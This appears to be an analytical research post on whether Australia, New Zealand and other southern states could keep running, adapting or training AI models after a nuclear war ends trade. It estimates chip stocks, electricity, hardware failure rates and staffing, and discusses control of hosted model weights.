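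Boyd and Wilson agree with Ord about food and that human extinction is unlikely. They disagree with him about technology, because his two reasons concern bombs and cold but don't address the loss of trade. New Zealand relies on other countries for fuel, machine parts, chemicals and electronics, and often for the specialists who repair its machinery. If those stopped arriving, Boyd and Wilson argue, the damage would build up slowly. Fuel would run down, irreplaceable parts would fail one after another, and people would lose trust in each other and in the government. Each failure would make others more likely, and past some point the country could settle into what they call a "non-digital, non-industrial, 18th century-level-agricultural state".

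They have some support from a 1980s study of nuclear war's effects on New Zealand, which concluded that society would be fundamentally disrupted even without an attack on the country or a change in climate. Wilson thinks New Zealand has become less resilient since then because it depends more on imported diesel and digital systems.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on resilience to global catastrophes, cites an estimate that Japan's production fell by around 80% in the Second World War because it lost around 30% of its industrial capacity. If losses multiply in that way, losing only a few kinds of import might stop much of a country's industry. But the review also gives examples of adaptation. American car makers switched to building fighter planes in the same war, and Cuba coped with limited trade and shortages of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.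 Neither is a close match for New Zealand after a nuclear war, because the car makers had a vast industrial economy to support them and Cuba was never cut off from the whole world.

Boyd and Wilson show that collapse is possible, but they don't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. Ord gives no reason to expect that industry could run without imports. Boyd is less pessimistic than the 18th-century scenario suggests. In the University of Otago's press release, he says that New Zealand could preserve an industrial society, but that doing so is not "plug-and-play" and would take years of planning. Ord's conclusion therefore better describes what New Zealand might achieve with preparation than what would happen without it.

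Whether islands could keep a technological society depends largely on how much trade they lost. Boyd and Wilson suggest that Australia and New Zealand could cooperate to widen the range of goods available to both. If the two countries kept trading, they would have more skills and materials between them than either has alone.

If the decline were gradual, a country returning to pre-industrial life might still run a data centre for the first few years, and the damaged great powers could be declining at the same time. The country could therefore hold a relative lead in AI for a while and later lose it. This is an inference from Boyd and Wilson's account of gradual failure, and they do not discuss AI.

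### Beyond islands

Because Boyd and Wilson studied only islands, their ranking leaves out Argentina and Uruguay, which can feed their entire populations after a war that produces 150 Tg of soot in Xia and colleagues' simulations. Jehn and colleagues considered every type of country and seven hazards: nuclear war, asteroid or comet impacts, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics and high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area.

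The reviewers found 3,200 records in a database search and narrowed them to 75 relevant documents. Subject experts added 77 more from their own knowledge, without a shared search method, for a total of 152. The reviewers noted each country that a document named as resilient or vulnerable. They also drew their own inferences about countries with the features the literature recommends, and counted both.

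Australia was the only country that the documents directly named as resilient in all three of the review's broad categories (loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure and disease). No country was resilient to everything, and Jehn and colleagues stress that even Australia would need continued trade for fuel, medicine and fertiliser. They judged Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand the next best placed for catastrophes that block sunlight, and saw favourable features in Uruguay and Chile.

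Jehn and colleagues warn that their review's findings about countries are illustrative and not a definitive ranking, partly because a few researchers who focus on Australia and New Zealand wrote many of the relevant papers. The review cites four documents that describe Australia as resilient to the climate and food effects of nuclear winter, and Boyd and Wilson helped to write two of them. They helped to write three of the five it cites for New Zealand. Boyd is also one of the review's authors. The review's agreement with the earlier island ranking is therefore only partly independent, and Uruguay may rank lower because few people have studied it.

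The review is more useful for showing that features that protect a country from one hazard can expose it to another. A large industrial base could make emergency food in a dark, cold world, but it usually relies on digital systems and long supply chains. An old power grid is inefficient but may be easier to run by hand after a cyberattack. A nuclear war could bring several of these hazards at once, since smoke would block sunlight and electromagnetic pulses would damage the grid. Australia's industrial strengths would help it cope with the loss of sunlight but might be a liability if the grid were damaged.

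For this reason, Jehn and colleagues decline to combine everything into one score. They say the available evidence can't settle whether low inequality matters more than making fertiliser domestically. They suggest separate indices for each hazard and each stage of a disaster, perhaps with weights that users can change. Boyd co-wrote the review, so this is partly a criticism of equal weighting by someone who had used it.

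Boyd and Wilson measured health security, one of their 13 factors, with the Global Health Security Index, which researchers could check against deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. The index generally predicted countries' excess deaths well, but it worked better for countries that are not islands. Islands tended to score lower, yet they had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Being able to close their borders probably helped them in a way the index did not capture. The other factors could have similar gaps. The pandemic also did not test how islands cope without trade, because most shipping continued.

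### Resilience without computing

None of the 13 factors measures computing or chip supply, so an island with no AI chips could still rank first. Internet use, secondary school completion and manufactured exports are poor proxies for AI capability. Internet use includes people whose data and software are on servers in another country, finishing secondary school doesn't qualify anyone to run a cluster of AI chips, and manufactured exports may have nothing to do with electronics.

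Internet use raises an island's position in Boyd and Wilson's ranking, but perhaps it should lower it, since Jehn and colleagues list low reliance on digital technology as an advantage when infrastructure fails. Both views are reasonable if the aim is to keep people alive and society orderly. But a country that wants to run AI models has to depend on electricity, cooling and electronics, which the review treats as a weakness.

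The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu lose little of their food production even after 150 Tg, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that some of their people could maintain traditional ways of life. That would be good for the islanders, but it would not give their countries the technological capability for any role in AI development.

A place in these rankings is therefore closer to a minimum requirement than to a forecast of who would lead. Australia's food surplus and larger industrial base give it more room for mistakes than New Zealand or Iceland, however the factors are weighted. But Jehn and colleagues count chips from Taiwan among the critical supplies on which the whole world depends, and Australia is no more self-sufficient in chips than Vanuatu.

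## What it takes to run, adapt and train AI models without trade

A southern state that lost its trade would have to work with the chips it already had. The table shows roughly what each level of capability needs. The chip and power figures come from the calculations below it. The team sizes are guesses based on a few known projects, since nobody seems to have published a list of this kind.

| | Running | Adapting | Training |
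|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 16 for one large model; about 1,000 for a national service | 8 for a small model; 100–300 for a large one | 1,500–15,000 for a strong model of 2023–25; about 70,000 for a frontier model of early 2025 |
| Electricity | 22 kW to 1.4 MW | 11 kW to 0.4 MW | 2–20 MW; 100 MW for the larger model |
| Cooling | Ordinary air conditioning at the low end | Ordinary air conditioning at the low end | A purpose-built plant |
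| Model weights | A stored open-weight model | A stored open-weight model | None, though a stored model can write training text |
| Data | Reference works, if possible | Up to a few billion tokens (words or parts of words) | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Skilled people | 5–20 | 10–50 | 50–200 |

### Running and adapting a stored model

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, has about 670 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 670 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, so R1 needs two servers. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of networking and cooling, the two servers use about 22 kW, which a small diesel generator could supply.

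R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters to generate each token, with roughly two operations per parameter. At a tenth of the chips' peak speed, two servers would produce about 20,000 tokens a second, enough to serve several hundred people at once. A thousand chips could serve tens of thousands. These are rough estimates, because moving data often slows a model more than the arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that accounts for this by comparing chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as speed. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

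A small model can be adapted with little computing power by distillation, which means training it on text that a stronger model has written. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which one eight-chip server could finish in three to seven days. R1's distilled version of that size scored 72.6% on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, while R1 itself scored 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Adapting all of R1 would take more than a hundred H100s, mainly because training a model needs several times as much memory as running it.

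Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's smaller distilled models often do worse at recalling facts. That would matter in a country that had lost the internet and wanted advice on cold-weather crops or generator repair. Such a country would do better to store a large model, along with a library of reference works to check its answers against.

R1's weights fit on one hard drive, and 15 trillion tokens of training text take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. Engineers would also need copies of the drivers and programming libraries that they normally download, and some commercial software stops working if it can't contact its maker's licence server. The supply of open weights could shrink even in peacetime. Meta, for example, argued for open models in 2024 but had partly backed away by 2026.

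### How much training a cluster can do

A simple formula gives the size of a training run:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a country set aside 100 MW for AI. At 1.4 kW each, that would power about 71,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. With 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the sum is:

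71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The next table compares this run with estimates from Epoch AI and shows how many chips each model would need for a 90-day run, calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Released | Training operations | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and models of its class | From 2023 | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | 3,700–15,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
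| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 55,000 |
| The 100 MW example | – | 2 × 10²⁶ | 71,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 180,000 |

According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, so the example run would have been at the frontier then. Epoch AI has no estimate for any run larger than Grok 4's, but frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the 100 MW cluster more than three years.

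The power figure is reasonable for H100s and pessimistic for newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW each, down from 1.5 kW a year earlier and 2 kW the year before that. But older hardware is still common. By July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) had counted about 461,000 working GPUs of the H100's generation and 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace-Blackwell type. Those totals cover only a small part of the world's chips, and private companies' clusters are the hardest to count.

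The 35% utilisation is optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main phase of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. At 15%, the example run would shrink to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training at 8-bit precision would recover some of the loss, since Denain and Wu put the peak speed about 50% higher at that precision.

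All of the electricity the computers use ends up as heat. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 3.6 million litres of water a day. Cooling with outside air saves water but needs more equipment. Nuclear winter would make air cooling easier, as long as the fans kept running.

Experiments would add to the total. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. At those shares, a project with a 90-day final run would occupy the whole cluster for 13 to 31 months, including experiments, though a country using existing methods could skip many of the experiments.

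The research computing budgets of two Chinese AI companies are small enough to be encouraging. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax's budget would rent 5,000 to 11,000 chips around the clock for a year, and Z.ai's would rent 8,000 to 16,000. But both companies could learn from frontier work that others were paying for. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. After a war, the best model a southern team could learn from would be one it had already stored.

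An isolated country would have one advantage in that it could train a model for longer. In peacetime a very long run is a poor choice, because better chips and methods arrive before it ends. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times, a trend that may soon end. A country that expected no new chips could let a run continue for a year. In that time, the imaginary state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the 100 MW cluster does in 90 days.

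But the country might have little reason to do a training run of that size. The run would use as much computing as frontier runs did in early 2025. Later methods would make the model better than the models of that time, but it could easily be worse than an open-weight model the country had saved in late 2026. For the first years after a war, adapting a stored model would usually be a better use of the chips.

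### Wear

If chips fail at a constant rate and nobody can replace them, the share still working is:

share left = (1 − annual failure rate)^years

At 5% a year, 77% remain after five years. At 10%, 59% remain.

Published failure data suggest that the second rate is more realistic. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours, while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 17% of its chips a year, but the real figure must be lower because many faults clear after a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois machine with 1,168 GPUs. The least reliable part of the GPU hardware was a small control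 processor, whose errors clear when the server is rebooted. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a worse record at IBM, where 2–5% of hardware failed each month and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If a cut-off country could repair none of them, a 2% monthly rate would leave 30% of its hardware after five years, and a 5% rate would leave 5%. These figures overstate the loss of chips, because a server with a dead power supply still contains eight working chips, and technicians can build one working machine from two broken ones. A loss of 10% a year is a reasonable assumption for a country with good technicians. Without them, 20% is more plausible, which would leave only a third of the chips after five years.

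A government could make its supply of chips last longer by keeping some switched off. If it had 10,000 chips, ran 5,000 and replaced the 500 that failed each year with stored ones, it could keep the same capacity for about ten years. This assumes that stored chips barely age.

Hardware failures disrupt training a model more than running one. In a large training run the chips work in step, so one fault can stop them all until engineers restart from a saved copy. If one of a hundred servers used only to run models breaks, the other 99 keep working. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, it restarted more than 105 times, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *ReviveMoE* cites a finding that dealing with failures took up 56% of that model's training time.

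Network equipment lasts longer than chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that at Alibaba 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches have critical errors or crash. Over five years each rate adds up to about 3%, so a small stock of spares would cover the failures. But when supporting equipment fails, it can stop the whole system. Cui and colleagues list eight outages of the whole Delta system, none of them caused by failed GPUs. Networks caused three, file storage two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one.

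There seem to be no comparable public figures for pumps and transformers at AI data centres. A good machine shop can make new seals and bearings for a pump. A large transformer needs special steel and a specialised factory, so a country without such a factory would have to take a replacement from another site, such as a closed smelter. Assuming a 2% chance of transformer failure each year, a site with only one main transformer would have about a 10% chance of losing power within five years, however many of its chips still worked.

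### Why no southern state could make new chips

Making an AI chip starts with design software, which comes mainly from a few American companies. The factory needs almost perfectly pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals, and Japan is a leading supplier of both. ASML's lithography machines print the circuit patterns. Other machines, mostly American, Japanese and Dutch, add and etch away the layers of material. Specialised plants, mostly in Taiwan, then join the finished processor to its fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. The factory's machines all need regular parts and visits from their makers' engineers, so even a complete factory in the Southern Hemisphere would gradually stop working if trade ended.

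China's experience shows how hard it is to replace these suppliers. China has a huge electronics industry and strong government support, and can still buy many of the materials and machines abroad. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could be around 1% by 2028. A southern state would start with far less industry and no foreign suppliers. It might eventually learn to make simple chips for radios and motor controls, but those would be useless for running a large model.

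### People, and AI agents as extra staff

A few system administrators, electricians and cooling technicians could keep a small cluster running. Adapting a model also takes people who can prepare data and tell whether the new version is better. Training needs specialists in areas such as distributed software, data and evaluation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that R1 builds on, lists about 200 contributors. Reproducing an existing model takes fewer people than inventing one. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. AlphaFold 2 was far smaller than a frontier language model, so the example is better evidence about know-how than about managing thousands of chips.

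AI agents could do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents complete research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

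The agents' success also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, which would spare a small team many night shifts. They succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. A country with a shrinking mixture of old chips would need a lot of that code, so it would still need human engineers.

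In a survey for the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. If that is right, 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without them. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI's staff have far more computing power than any southern team would.

Agents use chips too. EconoTimes reported that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. That would rent 33 to 67 chips for a day at the hourly prices above, so a hundred researchers could occupy several thousand. The true number is lower because list prices include a profit, but a country with 5,000 chips would have few left for experiments if it gave its engineers agents on this scale.

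How far agents can make up for missing chips is a matter of dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, METR thinks AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

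labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling labour, which here includes work by people and AI, would speed up progress by 46%. A team with a hundredth of a rival's computing would need about 43 times the rival's labour to progress as fast. The formula describes a well-equipped company and may not hold for such a large difference in computing, but it suggests that a state with few chips could not make up for the shortage by using AI agents, because they need chips too.

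Using agents also depends on having their weights, which OpenAI does not release. Engineers in other countries who used its agents over the internet would lose access as soon as the cable or the company's data centres failed. After that, they could run only agents whose open weights they had stored, and only on local chips. The best open-weight model is six to seven months behind on cyber skills. If the gap is the same in research, a team that had saved the best open-weight model might get results like those of OpenAI's agents in March, which finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. A team that had last saved a model in 2025 would get worse results.

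## Australia

Australia looks like the Southern Hemisphere's best candidate. It could feed its people in every war that Xia and colleagues simulated, Boyd and Wilson ranked it first among island refuges, and it exports coal and gas. American AI companies also want to use its data centres. But few of these data centres hold many AI chips today, and the best models Australians use run overseas and are reached by undersea cable. The country also hosts bases that an enemy of the United States might attack.

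### How many AI chips Australia has

In October 2026, the industry body Data Centres Australia and the research company DC Byte counted 163 operating data centres with a combined capacity of 1.6 GW, according to Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026). For 2025, McKinsey's *Australia's AI moment* gives a total of 1.5 GW and BCG's *Australia's Digital Infrastructure Challenge* (2026) gives 1.8 GW.

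At 1.4 kW per chip, 1.6 GW would be enough for more than a million H100-equivalents. Australia has far fewer, because capacity measures the power that computers could draw if every site were full, and most of the computers do work other than AI. McKinsey notes that Australian data centres have mainly served general cloud and business customers. A standard rack of servers draws 4 to 9 kW and an AI rack 40 to 300 kW, so an older building usually needs new wiring and cooling before it can take many AI chips.

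Electricity use is a better guide to what is installed. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the eastern grid, reports in *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026) that average demand from data centres rose from nearly 200 MW in January 2018 to more than 700 MW in June 2026. These figures exclude Western Australia and the Northern Territory, but Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) estimates that the eastern grid supplied 5.1 of the 5.2 TWh that data centres used nationally in the year to June.

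Nobody seems to publish the share of that electricity used for AI. If it were 10%, AI chips would draw 70 MW, enough for 50,000 H100-equivalents. A share of 5% would mean 25,000, and 20% would mean 100,000. Fifty thousand is a reasonable working figure, but it depends on a guess about the share and could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

McKinsey puts Australia's share of global computing at about 1.8%, which probably refers to data centres of every kind, since Australia's 1.5 GW is 1.7% of the 87 GW that BCG counts worldwide outside China. If the figure referred to AI chips, Australia would have 360,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Those chips would need about 500 MW, or some 70% of the electricity that all data centres on the eastern grid use, which can't be right because Australian sites mostly do ordinary cloud work.

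The working figure would be too low if one large project had opened on time. The Australian startup Firmus was building two AI data centres, in Melbourne and Tasmania, with 150 MW of power and Nvidia's GB300 chips, and expected them to open by April 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (2025). They could hold about 140,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kW each, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's newer fleet.

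The electricity figures suggest that Firmus was well short of that by June. AEMO attributes less than 1% of the year's data centre consumption to Tasmania, or under 50 GWh. Even if Firmus used all of it in the last three months of the year, the Tasmanian site would have averaged less than 23 MW. Total operating capacity in Australia rose by only 0.1 GW between April and September. The Melbourne site may have been further along, and both sites may have grown since.

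Fifty thousand H100-equivalents would be about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Australia's chips are also scattered among many owners and buildings, and only four of its data centres are larger than 100 MW. This matters little for running models, but to train a large one, a government would first have to truck thousands of chips to one place and wire them together.

### What the building boom could add

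The planned sites are far larger than the existing ones. The table converts some of them into H100-equivalents, at 1.4 kW each for today's chips and 1.1 kW each for new ones. Firmus and the cloud company Sharon AI are both part of Nvidia's plan, so the rows overlap.

| Site or plan | Power | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use today | About 70 MW | 50,000 | Working estimate |
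| Firmus's first two sites | 150 MW | 140,000 | Due in April, apparently only partly running by June |
| Sharon AI's 68,000 GPUs | Not given | At least 140,000 | Planned |
| One of four Western Downs buildings | 360 MW | 330,000 | Waiting for council approval |
| Nvidia's plan with eight operators | Up to 2 GW | 1.8 million | Target for 2027 |

NVIDIA (2026) announced the 2 GW plan in September. The announcement covers "land, power and shell capacity", and a shell is a building that is ready for chips but doesn't yet contain any. The Next Web's *Nvidia signs eight Australian data centre partners* adds that Nvidia doesn't say where the electricity would come from. If Australia did have 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, it would have as many as OpenAI had two years earlier, and its prospects after a war would be very different.

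The industry's own count also makes the target look unlikely. *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 0.4 GW was under construction in September. Another 5.2 GW was committed, with planning approval and financial backing. The whole pipeline came to 26.8 GW, but much of that is speculative. AEMO found that developers had cancelled 36% of the projects in development a year earlier, and it expects a new site to take five to ten years to reach its full load.

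CDC, one of Nvidia's partners, says it has 800 MW under construction in Australia and New Zealand, which is twice the industry's total for Australia alone but well short of 2 GW. The company may be counting sites where only early work has begun, or power for cooling as well as for computers.

Data Centres Australia expects 3.9 GW of data centre capacity to be operating by 2030, 2.3 GW more than now. *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future*, from the government's Clean Energy Finance Corporation, suggests that up to 84% of new facilities could host AI. On the more cautious assumption that AI gets half of the extra capacity and those sites are half full, Australia would gain about 520,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the present estimate. Australia could therefore have far more computing power after a war in 2030 than after one in 2027.

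The largest proposal is the Western Downs Digital Park, about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane. Its four buildings would have 1.44 GW for computers. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed lease papers for the first stage in September and hopes to start using it in 2027. Queensland's premier also expected the park to open that year (Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, 2026). At full size, it could use 47 GWh a day, about a quarter of Queensland's current electricity (MacroBusiness, *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity*, 2026).

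On 25 November the national environment regulator decided that the A$32 billion project needed no further federal assessment. Two days later Queensland's deputy premier told the local council to delay its decision while the state looked at electricity, water and other effects. The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) describes a 60-day freeze and a petition against the project with almost 25,000 signatures. Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) gives the length of the freeze as 60 business days. Either way the decision moves into 2027, which makes it harder for Anthropic to start that year as it had hoped.

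### Who would control the chips and the models

Australia's security agencies already worry about losing access to American AI. Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. She told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that the agency could use the most advanced frontier models, but this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that she wanted models hosted in Australia for extra resilience.

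At the same hearing, Chris Crozier, the Defence department's chief AI officer, said the military could not rely on technology based abroad, where "someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Crozier wanted the computing, applications, data and decisions kept in Australia, particularly in a conflict. Both officials were thinking of ordinary crises, but a nuclear war would be an extreme version of the same problem. McKinsey points out that Australia depends on a small number of ageing undersea cables that pass through a few chokepoints.

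So far, the government has sought to attract AI companies. In *Getting it right* (2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for views on rules for large data centres and on conditions for companies that train models in Australia. It describes "sovereign AI capability" as developing AI locally, partnering with the leading foreign companies and adopting AI across the economy. A senior department official told the inquiry that the aim was "access and influence". ChannelLife Australia covered a report that similarly argues that a country hosting much of the region's AI computing will have more say over AI standards.

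That kind of influence works only if the company still exists after the war. Australians would need to be able to start the machines, load the models and repair the software without help, and having the hardware in Australia doesn't guarantee that they could.

A company that keeps its weights secret would normally store them encrypted and decrypt them only on machines it trusts. If the keys were held in the United States, a server in Queensland might keep running the model after losing contact, but be unable to reload it after a power cut. Technicians with full access to the building might still have no way to decrypt the files. Training a model in Australia would also put its weights there, but presumably under the same protection. This is an inference from common security practice, because neither the companies nor the government has published what would happen to hosted models if the link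 to the United States were lost permanently.

The chips would be easier to take over than the weights. Nvidia says local partners will operate the sites in its plan, so Australian staff would have the passwords and know the equipment. American cloud companies manage their machines more centrally, so local technicians might have to erase those servers and reinstall everything, and some built-in security features could stop them. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets ministers give directions to data storage companies in serious incidents. A government facing famine abroad and shortages at home would probably use whatever powers it had, but legal power to seize servers would be of little use if technicians couldn't unlock them.

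Ministers could deal with part of this before a war by setting conditions for approving large sites. They could require a company to train Australian staff to run the site alone, and to leave a sealed copy of its weights and keys that the government could open only in a defined emergency. Companies might well refuse to hand over the weights because a spy might steal the copy. The government would not need such an agreement to obtain open-weight models, such as Nemotron, which Nvidia is promoting to Australian companies.

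Copyright is another obstacle in peacetime. AI companies can't currently train models in Australia on Australian material, and an official from the Attorney-General's Department called this the companies' "key concern". A government could suspend the restriction in an emergency, but that would be too late to matter much, because the restriction already affects whether companies build large training clusters in Australia.

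### Electricity, fuel and spare parts

Electricity is probably Australia's greatest advantage. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents would need only about 0.4% of the eastern grid's power, of which all data centres use 3%. Coal still provides around half of the grid's electricity, and the country mines far more coal than it burns. Most of the gas produced in the eastern states goes to export plants in Queensland. If trade stopped, much of this gas could go to power stations instead, at least where pipelines have room.

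If a nuclear winter cut Australian sunlight by 75%, the global figure in Coupe's 150 Tg simulation, solar output would fall by roughly as much for a year or more. Replacing coal with solar is therefore a mild disadvantage in this unlikely case. Xinhua's *Australian data center power demand to rise 7-fold by 2035-36* (2026) reports that record amounts of new generation are making up for the coal and gas plants that are closing, while BCG says that decisions to build new wind, solar and gas plants have largely stalled in recent years. Both can be true, because plants that open now got their funding some time ago.

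Australia has plenty of coal but could still run out of diesel, because it imports most of its refined fuel and much of the crude oil for its own refineries. The fuel disruption of 2026 was mild compared with a total loss of trade. Mines use diesel for trucks and bulldozers, railways use it to haul coal, and repair crews need it to reach broken power lines. Data centres also rely on diesel generators when the grid fails, and they usually keep enough fuel on site for a day or two.

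Some power stations need less diesel than others. At Loy Yang in Victoria, large electric excavators dig brown coal and conveyor belts carry it to power stations beside the mine. Transmission lines run from there to Melbourne, which now has a larger pipeline of data centres than Sydney. The Kogan Creek power station in Queensland, near the Western Downs site, also gets its coal by conveyor from a neighbouring mine, but that mine uses diesel machinery. One 360 MW data centre building would take about half of the station's output. If fuel ran short, it would make sense to concentrate the surviving AI chips near plants like these and let the others close.

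Shortages of spare parts would take longer to cause problems. Unlike most southern states, Australia has a factory that makes large transformers, in Melbourne, but it needs imported electrical steel. Australia also imports most of its turbine blades, control electronics, and pumps and valves for liquid-cooling systems. Its large grid would provide more parts to salvage than a small one, which could keep a few important sites running for years after the grid as a whole had begun to decline.

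Water should be less of a worry, at least at CDC's newer sites, where the company says the cooling consumes none.

### People

Running and adapting models takes dozens of skilled people, and Australia has them. Two companies in Nvidia's announcement already alter open models for their own products. Heidi, which makes software for doctors, adds its own medical training to a Nemotron model. Atlassian, a large business software company, uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two of the main ways to change how an existing model behaves. Nvidia is describing its own customers and may overstate their work, but these are the skills needed to adapt models.

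Universities also have suitable equipment. Austrade's *Dell bolsters Australia’s sovereign AI ambitions with high-performance computing infrastructure* describes MAVERIC, a research supercomputer that should let scientists train language models locally. It uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, which links 72 GPUs in each rack. One rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, enough to adapt a large open-weight model.

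Far fewer Australians have trained a frontier model, because no company trains one in Australia. Many Australians with that skill work in California. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told the inquiry that the government's AI Safety Institute had already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley, and that local training would bring more home. Anyone still in California when the war began would probably be unable to return.

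McKinsey also reports shortages of electrical and mechanical engineers, and after a war a small AI project might find them harder to recruit than AI researchers. A power engineer who could keep a computing cluster cool could also keep a water pumping station or fertiliser plant running, and most governments would put water and fertiliser first. AI researchers have fewer other uses in an emergency.

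### Bases that an enemy might attack

The climate studies assume that Australia escapes attack. Toby Ord thought that the south-east, where most Australians live, would escape, and he may be right. The assumption is much less safe for several bases elsewhere in Australia that the United States uses or plans to use.

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, controls American spy satellites and passes on warnings of missile launches. A radio station at North West Cape, on the western coast, sends messages to submerged submarines. American and British submarines are due to begin regular stays at HMAS Stirling, a naval base just outside Perth, in 2027. In the north, Australia and the United States have been expanding the Tindal air base to hold up to six B-52 bombers.

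Destroying Pine Gap could deprive the United States of warning and intelligence, so an enemy might attack it in the first hours of a large war. Tindal and Stirling matter most as targets when bombers or submarines are there. The aircraft and submarines can leave at the first sign of danger, but an enemy might still want to destroy the runway, docks and repair shops.

Attacks on Pine Gap, North West Cape, Tindal and Stirling alone would leave most of Australia's AI computing untouched. AEMO says New South Wales and Victoria account for 96% of data centre demand on the eastern grid, and Sydney and Melbourne are both nearly 2,000 kilometres from Alice Springs, the closest town to Pine Gap. Few people live near the first three sites, but Stirling is near Perth, which has more than two million people. An attack there could kill many of them and send others east, and the government would have little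 attention left for AI. Fallout could also reach farmland, depending on the wind and whether the bombs exploded at ground level.

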